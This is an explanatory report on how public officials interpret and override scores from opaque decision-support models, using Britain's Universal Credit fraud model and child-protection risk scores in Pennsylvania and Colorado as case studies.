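# How public officials interpret recommendations from opaque decision-support models

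## What officials see of a learned model, and what stays hidden

A decision-support model is software that gives a public official a score, ranking, forecast, summary or recommendation and leaves the decision to the official. Welfare offices use such models to choose which claims to check, and child-protection hotlines, criminal courts, chemicals regulators and hurricane forecasters also use them. Some are rule-based systems, whose rules were written by people and can be followed by anyone with enough patience. Others are learned models, whose rules were derived by software from records of past cases, called training data. An official using a learned model often has no way to check the result.

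A caseworker who receives a high risk score must decide whether to follow or override it, and either choice could be a mistake. How well they choose depends partly on what they know about the model, and public bodies vary widely in what they tell their staff.

### A written rule and a learned score

Under Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, the same claimant deals with both kinds of system. Suppose she has £6,525 in savings. *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013* count each £250 above £6,000, and any remainder, as £4.35 of monthly income. She is £525 over, which is two full steps and a remainder, so the office assumes an income of £13.05 a month. The Child Poverty Action Group works through the same calculation in its guide *Savings and capital*. She could not get the benefit if she had more than £16,000, the limit in regulation 18.

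A caseworker can redo this calculation by hand, show it to the claimant and find the error if someone counted an account twice. The caseworker can do this even if the rule isn't sensible, and can also see that a yield of £4.35 a month on £250 is about 21% a year, far more than any ordinary savings account pays.

Suppose she asks for an advance to cover the weeks before her first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, scores such requests with a learned model. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes it as a "supervised binary classifier", meaning it learned from past cases with known outcomes to sort new ones into two classes. The model takes claim data and outputs a probability that the request is fraudulent. If it classes the request as high risk, an employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the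 request.

This employee sees nothing of the model. DWP sends no risk rating with the case, does not tell the employee that a model picked it, and mixes in randomly chosen requests as a control group. The stated reason is to guard against human bias, which makes some sense because nobody can defer to a score they don't know about. But the employee also can't ask what set this request apart, or whether the model tends to make mistakes about people like this claimant.

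Outsiders don't learn much more. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields of the record that DWP had blanked out because it said the details could help fraudsters. The department also denied, in a written answer of October 2026 in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it used machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That is compatible with the Advances model, which refers requests for a payment decision, but a hurried reader could conclude that no such model exists.

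Universal Credit staff also work with other learned models. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes one that predicts from the words of a claimant's message whether it may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent messages sooner. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported a trial of a model that selects existing claims for review, again with staff making every decision.

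### From past cases to a flag

The pipeline is every step from choosing the data to showing a score or advice on the screen. An official usually sees only the last step, but every step affects what the score means. DWP withholds most details of its pipeline, so some of the numbers below are invented.

Developers start by choosing a population and a period, for instance all requests for an advance between two dates. The model picks up whatever was peculiar to those people and that period. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who built or managed learned models for public bodies in five countries. The interviews date from late 2016, well before language models reached government offices, but the mishaps they describe are still instructive. One police modeller was predicting when the force would need staff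 for missing-person calls. A mother kept ringing whenever her child was out after ten at night, then rang back half an hour later to say the child was safe. The model treated her calls as a pattern of children going missing at ten o'clock, until the modeller removed them from the data by hand.

Past decisions also affect the data. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024), a review of public-sector models, describes an employment office that predicts long-term unemployment. If the office gave some job seekers extra help in the past and it worked, those people look low-risk in the records. An official who reads their low score as "needs no help" would withdraw the help that kept the score low.

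The target is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it is often a proxy for what the official cares about. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that their model used conviction as a proxy for offending, which matters if police and courts convict some groups more readily than others. In American healthcare, developers used expected cost as a proxy for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. Choosing a target is partly a policy choice, and it can have large effects. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research on US tax audits which found that predicting the amount of misreported income, instead of the probability of misreporting, spread audits far more evenly between rich and poor.

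Officials can easily misread a model's inputs in two ways. They may assume that the model uses everything in the file, when it may use very little of it. A contractor who built a knife-crime score for a city police force started with 18,000 variables and finished with eight. Officials may also assume that leaving an input out removes its influence. After discussions with DWP, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which protects EU citizens' rights in Britain, was assured that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the Advances model. Yet DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that non-UK nationals were more likely than UK nationals to be flagged, though they were no more likely to be refused once an employee had reviewed the claim. Other details of a claim can correlate with nationality even when nationality is not an input.

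Training sets how much each input counts. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the software gives each input a weight, adds the weights that apply to a case to a starting value, and turns the total *z* into a probability with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A fraud model might have a starting value of −4.0, a weight of 1.2 for a bank account opened in the past month, and a weight of 0.9 for an earlier advance within the year. A claimant with both has *z* = −4.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 = −1.9, which gives a fraud probability of 13%. With only the new account, *z* is −2.8 and the probability is 5.7%.

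The weight of 1.2 means that, other inputs being equal, the model puts the odds of fraud about 3.3 times higher for people with new accounts. The weight doesn't show that opening an account is suspicious, since someone who has just left a violent partner may need one too. A weight may also reflect where investigators happened to look. Veale and colleagues describe a police force that received few reports of human trafficking until a tip-off led officers to check car washes. The force's model then predicted trafficking only at car washes.

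Developers test the finished model on past cases that they kept out of training, but the headline figure from this test can badly mislead. Suppose there are 10,000 stretches of road and ten of them will have an accident tomorrow. A model flags ten stretches and gets two right. It wrongly flags eight and misses eight, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 20%. A model that never predicted an accident would be 99.9% accurate. A police modeller who had this problem found that senior managers were delighted with what looked like 100% accuracy, but that people really understood "a 1/5 chance of an accident here tomorrow".

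DWP reports that the Advances model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. If 2 in 100 random requests were fraudulent (an invented rate), 6 in 100 flagged requests would be, and the other 94 claimants would be honest. The threefold figure is an average, and the model's performance varied by age. DWP compared how often the model flagged each age group with how often an employee then refused the payment. Both rates were higher for claimants under 35 than for those aged 35 to 44, which the department took as a sign of good targeting. For some other age groups, the model flagged claimants more often, but employees refused the payment less often.

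An agency may show the model's probability directly or convert it into bands. If it sorts cases into ten bands of equal size, the top band holds the riskiest tenth of cases, whatever their actual risk. If 2% of all cases are fraudulent, the average for band 10 might be 8%, which a caseworker who sees "10 out of 10" is unlikely to guess.

Someone then has to set the threshold above which a case needs attention. That threshold depends on staff time and the consequences of each kind of error, as well as on risk. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, an average of about £570 each. If a review costs £20 in staff time (again an invented figure) and saves £570 whenever the request is fraudulent, reviews pay for themselves once the probability of fraud passes 3.5%. A request just above that threshold would be labelled "high risk" despite having a 96% chance of being honest.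 This calculation leaves out the effect on honest claimants, for whom a DWP review means a median delay of one day.

Finally, models change when they are retrained. DWP retrains this one if its performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities, and it promised to do so after the 2025 results. A caseworker who has spent two years learning to interpret another model's scores may find that the same score now means something else. Retraining also risks reinforcing a model's earlier predictions. If police patrol the areas that a model marks as high-risk, they make more arrests there, and the next version is trained on those arrests. Random referrals like DWP's help reduce this risk because they also produce outcomes for requests that the model would have let through.

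### Five types of system

How much of a pipeline anyone can inspect depends on the kind of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types. It separates types only when a technical difference changes what people in or around government can do with the system.

| Type | Where its behaviour comes from | What experts can examine | Example |
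|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules in code | Each rule, though thousands may interact | Benefit eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California |
| Glass-box | Software learns rules from past cases | The learned rules, such as the weights of a regression | A child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
| Black-box | Software learns more complex rules for one task | Mainly how the system behaves under test | Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool |
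| General-purpose | A provider, usually outside the agency, trains a model on broad material, and the agency adapts it | Outputs, with little access to the training | New York City's MyCity chatbot |
| Agentic | A general-purpose model pursues goals over many steps, using tools | The course of its actions while it runs | Estonia's Bürokratt, in its planned form |

Agentic systems are a subset of general-purpose systems, which are a subset of black-box systems. Hand-coded systems are rule-based, and their rules can be readable without being fair or simple. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule is clearly worded but could still exclude women who have been on maternity leave.

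The boundary between glass-box and black-box models is a matter of degree, and practitioners draw it in different places. Rystrøm and colleagues count random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, as black boxes. Yet the tax agencies that Veale and colleagues visited chose logistic regressions and random forests over neural networks because they wanted something they could explain to colleagues. Outsiders can't tell which type the Advances model is, because "supervised binary classifier" fits both and DWP withholds the architecture.

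General-purpose systems pose a different problem for officials. They can produce a fluent explanation along with an answer, but the explanation may not match what produced the answer. MyCity, which New York set up to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

Of 91 much-cited papers on AI in public administration, Rystrøm and colleagues found 50 that gave too little detail to tell which type of system they had studied. This matters because a finding about how officials treat a single risk score may not apply to a page of generated text.

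### Why a simple model can still be opaque

A model is opaque to someone who cannot understand how it works. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), identifies three causes: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical skill, and the character and scale of machine learning itself, which can prevent even experts from understanding a model. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and training or a better explanation can make up for missing skill, but these remedies do little about complexity.

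The invented fraud model above has three numbers in it, and a statistician would understand it at a glance. Despite its simplicity, it is as opaque as a neural network to a caseworker who sees only "13%" or a red flag. The screen doesn't show the weights, and even if it did, the caseworker would need to know that they add up on a scale of log-odds and that 1.2 is a large weight. "Glass-box" describes what an expert with access can inspect, but most officials are not experts and many have no access.

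Publishing a model's weights therefore solves only part of the problem. Veale (2017) notes in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* that the British and Dutch prison systems publish the weights of the regressions they use to predict reoffending. These weights are very useful to an auditor, but probably not to a prison officer working to a deadline. Critics often blame trade secrets for opacity, but Veale found that they did not come up as an issue in his interviews, because agencies had built many of the systems themselves or kept the rights to them. Trade secrets are more likely to be an issue with general-purpose models, which agencies mostly get from outside providers.

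Sometimes an agency deliberately withholds information about a model from its own officials. The head of analytics at one tax agency told its auditors what the model predicts (for example, bankruptcy within six months) and which businesses it covers, but not which indicators had raised a given firm's risk. The concern was that auditors would look for those indicators instead of examining the firm.

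### Familiar cases and changed caseloads

A model is more reliable on cases like those it learned from, so it helps to know how closely new cases resemble the training data. But a single case can differ from that data even when the caseload as a whole resembles it, and vice versa.

Suppose an agency trains and tests a model on a caseload in which 900 of every 1,000 claimants are employees and 100 are self-employed. The model is correct for 95% of the employees and 60% of the self-employed, so it gets 855 + 60 = 915 right, or 91.5%. A change in the law then brings in many more self-employed people, who make up half of the next 1,000 claimants. The model now gets 475 + 300 = 775 right, or 77.5%, even though neither the model nor its accuracy for each group has changed.

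Statisticians call such a difference between the training data and current cases a distribution shift. In this example only the mix of cases changed. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe a harder type, in which the link between inputs and outcome changes. Suppose 12% of cases with a bank account opened the month before used to involve fraud. Then a popular bank closes, thousands of honest people open new accounts, and the rate falls to 3%. The model still gives 12%. New policies, a changing labour market, a pandemic, or fraudsters who adapt to the checks can all cause this kind of shift. The researchers note that public bodies often lack the technical staff to watch for it.

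A model's accuracy across the whole caseload can overstate or understate its accuracy for the single case an official is deciding. After the law changed, the model was still right for 95% of employees, so a warning that "the caseload has shifted" would give little reason to doubt an employee's score. Before the change, the overall figure of 91.5% greatly overstated the model's accuracy for self-employed people. Chemical regulators deal with this problem by stating the range of substances for which they will trust a model, called its applicability domain.

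Any such check can only compare what someone has recorded. Police in one of Veale and colleagues' cases used a model to map burglary risk. Intelligence officers went over the maps by hand, since they might know, for example, that the local government had just changed all the locks in a building. The new locks were not in the model's inputs, so no measure of similarity built from those inputs could have distinguished that building from the many others like it in the data. What a caseworker notices in an interview is often missing from the inputs too. A case may also look strange on paper but turn out as the model predicted, because the strange part has no bearing on the outcome.

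### Relying on a model, and when not to

Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" to mean following a model where it is right and departing from it where it is wrong. How often officials override a model is a poor measure of this. If a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, an official who overrides it in exactly the 20 cases where it is wrong makes 100 correct decisions. An official who overrides it in 20 cases chosen at random corrects 4 errors on average but reverses 16 correct results. That leaves 68 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 the official would have made by always following the model.

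Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a reluctance to use a model even when it outperforms people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite evidence that users lose faith quickly after seeing a model make a mistake. Both occur in government, sometimes in the same organisation. In one national police force, motorcycle officers were happy to be sent from one high-risk spot to the next, while helicopter pilots disliked being told to go left. A justice-ministry modeller said that staff used the model's output only when it matched their intuition. Statistics would show those officials complying with the model, even though it would rarely change their decisions.

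Giving officials more freedom to depart from a model's recommendations does not reliably improve their decisions. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research in which people who could adjust a model's recommendations were more willing to use them, but tended to decide less accurately. To override well, an official must be able to tell the model's good advice from its bad, and four kinds of knowledge might make that possible.

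Knowledge of the pipeline covers where the data came from, what the target records and what the model leaves out. A caseworker could learn from it that "fraud" means "a colleague refused the payment", or that nobody recorded the changed locks. Knowledge of similarity covers how closely this case, or this year's caseload, resembles the training data. A factor explanation lists the inputs that are supposed to have counted most towards one recommendation. The tax agency that kept such lists from its auditors gave call-centre staff client-specific explanations to use when taxpayers rang to complain about refused deductions. Veale and colleagues could not establish whether the system being explained was learned or rule-based.

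The last of the four kinds is the track record, meaning how often the model has been right, preferably in cases like the one at hand. This depends on who decides what counts as right. DWP treats a flag on an advance as correct if an employee then refuses the payment. Those employees don't know about the score, so their refusals are at least a separate judgement. If they could see it, some would refuse because of it, and the model's record would improve without the model getting any better.

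## Child-protection risk scores in Pennsylvania and Colorado

Researchers have studied how child-protection staff used a risk score from 1 to 20 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, and in Douglas and Larimer counties, Colorado. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan at Auckland University of Technology built closely related learned models for all three counties. The counties differed in how much their staff knew about what went into the score, so comparing them gives some evidence on whether such knowledge helps.

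Staff in each county face much the same decision when someone, often a teacher or a police officer, reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. They either screen the report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, in which case the family may never learn of the report. They usually decide within minutes. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through an unnecessary and intrusive visit.

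### What the score predicts

The score ranks children by the estimated chance that the authorities will remove them from home within two years. Developers divided the estimates into 20 bands of roughly equal size, so a child who scores 20 is in about the riskiest 5%. As with the fraud bands described earlier, the number of the band is not a probability. In Larimer County, a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, a 15 meant 14% and a 20 meant 48%, according to Grimon and Mills (2025) in *Better Together?*. In Douglas County a 20 meant 35%, and any score below 9 meant less than 5%, as Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

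A caseworker who moved from Douglas to Larimer would therefore need to take a score of 20 more seriously. In both counties, a child with the top score was still more likely to stay at home than to be removed.

The models predict whether a child will be removed from home, but staff care about harm. A child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and removal depends partly on what the agency does. One Allegheny call screener pointed out that the risk of removal is "inherently going to be increased by our involvement", since only the agency can remove children. Predictions of removal are still informative about harm. Grimon and Mills checked the Larimer scores against hospital records, which the developers had not used, and found that children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment.

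Allegheny's first version was harder to interpret because it also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and it displayed the highest score that any child in the family received on either prediction. A family could therefore score 20 because another report was likely. The county later stopped predicting repeat reports. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in a 2024 research review, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, that high scores could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect.

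The county's public descriptions of the model's target still vary. The 2024 review says the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says it estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years", and another version of the same page refers to future involvement in child welfare. Unless the county has changed the target since 2024, calling it "harm" overstates what the model predicts.

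All three models rely heavily on records of a family's past. Allegheny's developers started with about 800 items from administrative records, including child-welfare, criminal-justice and behavioural-health data. The Douglas model uses 460 predictors from child-welfare and public-benefit records. The Larimer model has several hundred inputs, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection.

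Neither Colorado model uses the allegation that staff are deciding about, so a child whose family has no history may get a low score even when the caller has just described a serious injury. The developers' documents suggest that staff already have the caller's account but struggle to digest years of records, so the model summarizes the records and staff make the decision. In Larimer, the developers agreed on the inputs with the county and meant the score to complement staff judgement.

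Leaving the allegation out of the model was a choice, since Allegheny added broad categories of allegation to its model in 2018 after workers asked for them. The omission gives staff a simple rule for combining the score with what they know, but it also prevents the model from learning when a particular history makes a particular allegation more worrying.

### What Allegheny's hotline workers believed

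Allegheny County has used its tool since August 2016, and its web page still described it as in use at the end of October 2026. The county has changed both the model and the screen since some of the research on its staff took place. By 2024, call screeners no longer saw a number for the highest scores. If a family scored 18 or more and had a child under 16, the screen instead showed a "high-risk protocol" that set the default decision to an investigation. Supervisors regularly overrode this default.

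Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The county had published detailed documentation of the model online but chose to tell its own staff very little, because it worried that they might adjust the data they entered to get the score they wanted. Staff remembered training on how to run the tool, but few could recall being told which inputs it used, and one call screener asked the researchers how it worked.

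The workers made up for this by developing theories about how the model worked. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising scores with each other, and reran cases without a relative to see how the score changed. Kawakami and colleagues compared these theories with the model's documented inputs.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | Correct |
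| Contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct: some criminal-justice and substance-abuse records raised it, records of neurotic disorders slightly lowered it, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
| More people on a report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but a larger number of children lowered it |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
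| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong after 2018, when the type of allegation became an input |

These guesses were fairly good, and some supported sensible overrides. Workers knew, for example, that separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute and that repeated reports raise the score, so they had a reason to discount a high score in such a case. But they mostly had no way to tell which guesses were right. One call screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect, then added new allegations to an old case and saw the score rise. A supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. Experiences like these led some workers to consider the tool unreliable.

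Secrecy did not clearly prevent gaming either. One worker said they did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, in case this raised the score unfairly. Several workers wanted to know more about the inputs. One suggested that the screen could list the top three influences on each score, much like the factor explanations that Swedish caseworkers see for job seekers.

Staff also had reasons to follow the score other than believing it. They knew that an analytics team reviewed how often they overrode the highest scores, and some said that they occasionally screened in a family against their own judgement. One call screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched this person switch from screening out to screening in because the score was high, although it was too low to trigger the mandatory rule. The study had only 13 participants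 and no data on what happened to the children, so it can't show whether the workers' theories improved their decisions overall.

### Scores corrupted by a technical fault

An accidental data error allowed a larger test. After launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros when they should have found records. The model could therefore score a parent with a long history as if they had none, so staff saw some incorrect scores.

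De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on screen. Their data ran from January 2015 to December 2017, covering a period before the tool was introduced and its first 17 months in use. After excluding cases in which the law required an investigation or one was already open, they had 11,802 reports, many involving more than one child. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show how staff responded to errors.

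At that time, a removal score of 18 or more meant staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen the family out. Staff screened in 66% of all cases flagged this way, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. So they were more sceptical of the false flags, but still sent investigators to more than half of these families.

Staff corrected for errors better when the displayed score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators' later decisions support this. Of the families they visited in that range, investigators opened a child-welfare case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others. When a score was too high, staff showed little sign of correcting for it except among the highest scores.

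These results don't show that anyone noticed the fault. Staff had the call itself and could look up the original records, including those the model had missed. They may have read the file, reached a view and given the score little weight. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well. The researchers are unsure whether showing staff the model's inputs would have helped, because staff might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records.

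The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard. It shows what the model should have produced, but doesn't establish whether the child was in danger. Some inputs had also changed for ordinary reasons, such as the agency later identifying a different person as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected these changes to matter less than the zeros, but information the agency learned later may have improved some of the "correct" scores.

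Staff took some account of the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after launch, but among cases whose recalculated score called for the mandatory flag, the share rose from 58% to 71%. Over a slightly different period, December 2016 to November 2018, staff agreed with 61% of the automatic flags, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Staff seem to have used the score while correcting some of its worst errors. They knew little about the model, and access to the underlying records probably helped them more.

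### Douglas County's recorded meetings

Douglas County told its staff more about its model, giving them three hours of training before the 2019 launch on how the developers had built it and how well it predicted. Trainers also emphasized that the score did not assess the current allegation or determine the response (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*). Staff practised with past cases.

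In Douglas County, small teams meet each morning to review the previous day's reports. The county tried showing them the score at the start of the discussion, but some people worried that a team that saw a high score would screen the family in without further thought. The county settled on showing the score after the team reached a preliminary decision.

Eiermann and colleagues obtained recordings of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score and others to work without it, so the score was shown for only some of the reports. The recordings capture what caseworkers said while deciding, whereas most research relies on later interviews or outcome statistics.

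After the training, usually one person in the room could explain what the scores meant, but some caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know which records the model used. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed the middle ones. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores useless. The same screen showed the predicted removal rate for each score, but the teams discussed only the score.

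Knowing the removal rate might have helped them. Removal rates rise steeply only near the top of the scale, so a 12 out of 20 can look like a moderately high risk when removal is unlikely. In Larimer's figures, for example, the chance of removal is just 14% at a score of 15. "Removal is unlikely" is more informative than "neutral", though it wouldn't tell a team whether to investigate.

Caseworkers also wrongly assumed that the model counted parents' criminal records, perhaps because they looked up these records themselves at each meeting. In one case, a child had been injured in an altercation with their mother, and the file included several criminal-justice entries. A caseworker speculated that without those entries the score "would be a 1", because the tool didn't account for the injury. The caseworker was right about the injury, but the model hadn't used the parents' criminal records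 either.

This mistake can affect a decision. Suppose that a father has two convictions for assault and the child scores 6. A caseworker who thinks the model counted the convictions will conclude that the risk is low despite them. But the model did not count them, so the caseworker should probably adjust the risk upwards. A caseworker might also dismiss a score of 19 by attributing it to old convictions, when something else in the family's history produced it.

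Teams accepted scores that matched their decisions, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question one. When a score conflicted with a team's decision, caseworkers looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. They said it gave too much weight to history or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some of these objections were reasonable, since the model did not have the caller's account. But teams that scrutinize only conflicting scores can miss errors in the scores that match their decisions.

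Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions to screen in. In their logistic regression, each extra point on the scale changed the log-odds of screening in by −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04. This implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.06 per point. The estimate is very imprecise because the sample was small. Over a ten-point difference in score, the interval is consistent with the odds of screening in falling by more than 60% or rising by nearly 80%.

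The recordings are better evidence that scores rarely changed decisions. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score did so. In one, a team had screened out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. A score of 16 prompted a caseworker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Nobody knows whether the original decisions would have led to worse outcomes.

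The developers trained the model on records from the Denver metropolitan area but left out Douglas County. An outsider might have objected to this, but the reported objections did not mention it. Douglas is unusually rich, with a median household income of about $109,000 and a poverty rate of 3.7% when Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote their report, so families there might differ from those in the training data in ways that affect the predictions. The developers did check the scores against serious incidents involving local children, and they judged the model well calibrated across groups by race, age and gender. Experiments covered later test whether telling people about training data improves their decisions.

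### Larimer County's randomized trial

Grimon and Mills ran a much larger study in a Colorado county, unnamed in their paper but identified as Larimer in Allegheny's 2024 review. For 17 months from November 2020, they randomly assigned families to have their scores shown to staff or withheld. Families who were referred again kept their original assignment. The trial covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers, who made decisions in teams of around six.

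According to Grimon and Mills, these workers had contributed to the tool's design and knew what the model included and left out. Training used examples in which the score conflicted with the legal rules on when to investigate. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, yet state law required an investigation. A child with a long history could get a high score even though the new allegation didn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, so staff should not investigate.

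Staff were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Children whose scores were available later had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 15 per 100 children instead of 21. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction is wide, from roughly 6% to 51%.

This result comes from a subsample of 3,431 children reported in the first year of the trial. Grimon and Mills did not specify this subsample in advance. They chose it because children reported later had less time for injuries to show up, and because staff could see everyone's scores once the trial ended. These reasons are sensible, and they report that their main hospital results hold in the full sample. But choosing a subsample afterwards gives researchers more chances to find a favourable result, so the 29% deserves less confidence than if they had planned the subsample.

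Results on the other hospital measures were mixed. An index combining five types of visit fell by 0.06 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant change. Visits that doctors had explicitly coded as maltreatment barely changed, though they were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Visits for cancer and COVID-19 did not change, which suggests that families weren't simply avoiding hospitals.

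The staff achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, not by investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. They screened in about 30% of reports with or without the tool. Investigators who visited families found injuries on about 11% of children if the team had seen the score and 6% if it hadn't. Children whom the teams screened out also had somewhat less harm afterwards when the score had been available, although this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

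The score, which was based on past data, helped staff choose better without making them follow it. Grimon and Mills think it did so by freeing staff's attention for information outside the model. They searched the teams' notes for certain words and found that teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention custody or the other children in the family, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time and urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

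This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the trial's results. The increase in family words was only marginally significant. The researchers had not planned the text analysis when they registered the trial, and they settled on these groups of words after two more open-ended methods found no pattern. They also can't rule out that displaying any score at all would have reminded staff to think about family history.

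### Comparing the two Colorado counties

Larimer's workers may have done better because they understood what the model left out, but the counties also differed in several other ways that could explain the result.

| | Douglas | Larimer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of inputs | Staff had heard that the score excluded the allegation, but many were unsure which records it used | Staff knew what the model included and excluded, and had helped to design the tool |
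| When the team saw the score | After a preliminary decision | After hearing the allegation, before deciding |
| Chance of removal at a score of 20 | 35% | 48% |
| Main evidence | Recordings of 41 meetings | Hospital and agency records from a randomized trial |
| Main finding | Two decisions changed because of a high score | 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries |

In both studies, random assignment determined who saw the score, but neither study randomized what staff knew about the inputs. A proper test would show everyone the score and tell only a random half what the model leaves out. Without such a test, the timing of the score could explain the difference just as well. A Larimer team could use the score to direct its discussion, whereas a Douglas team had already reached a decision and mainly had to consider whether to change it.

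The difference in knowledge may also be smaller than it looks, because both counties taught staff that the score excluded the allegation. Larimer's staff might have been more receptive because they helped design the tool, regardless of what they had learned about its inputs.

It is also unclear whether the score helped less in Douglas. Eiermann and colleagues had no data on later injuries, and Larimer's staff didn't screen in more high-scoring children either. Someone who looked only at Larimer's decisions might have concluded that the score made no difference. Eiermann and colleagues also cite a larger Douglas County trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, in which staff with access to scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases. The Larimer result is good evidence that a score can help staff who know its limits, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from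 that knowledge.

### When an override is justified

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example that helps distinguish good overrides from bad ones. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. You should abandon the formula's prediction, even if it usually beats your own judgement, because the broken leg is a reliable fact that the formula didn't use and that has a large effect on the outcome.

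Kawakami and colleagues describe a case in Allegheny County in which a family had a high score, apparently because the model had included the father's records. The call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. There was no other sign of immediate danger, and the workers overrode the score.

The size of the correction depends on how well the new fact distinguishes children who will be removed from those who won't. A child who scores 20 in Larimer has a 48% chance of removal, or odds of 48 to 52. If fathers like this one were five times as common among top-scoring children who stay at home as among those who are removed (an invented figure), the odds would become 48 to 260, and the chance of removal would drop to 16%. If they were only 1.2 times as common, the chance would drop to 43%, which gives little reason to treat the case differently.

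Many objections to the scores in Douglas County were weaker than a "broken leg", meaning a decisive fact that the model lacks. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the earlier reports and the parents' substance use were "from the past". But the model relies largely on past records, and its developers had fitted it to what later happened to families with such histories. Discounting the history again risks counting the same consideration twice. In another case, parents accused of alcohol abuse had been sober for two weeks, and caseworkers guessed that the score was high "probably because of the alcohol". Two weeks of sobriety is weak evidence about the next two years, and the caseworkers didn't know whether alcohol had affected the score.

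Officials can't tell whether a model already accounts for a fact unless they know its inputs, so knowing what it omits should help. A caseworker who knows that criminal records are missing can consider them separately, and one who knows that earlier reports are included can avoid adjusting for them again. But the caseworker must still judge how much a missing fact matters, which a list of inputs doesn't show. Meehl expected real "broken legs", facts that justify overriding a prediction, to be rare, but people who are free to override a model may think they see them often.

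An override can also be right when the prediction is sound. Staff may have to screen out an allegation that falls short of the legal definition of abuse, even though the child's long-term risk of removal is high, and they must investigate when a caller credibly describes sexual abuse, regardless of the score. The score predicts long-term risk, while the official must decide whether the current allegation calls for an investigation, so it matters that officials know what the score predicts as well as what data it uses.

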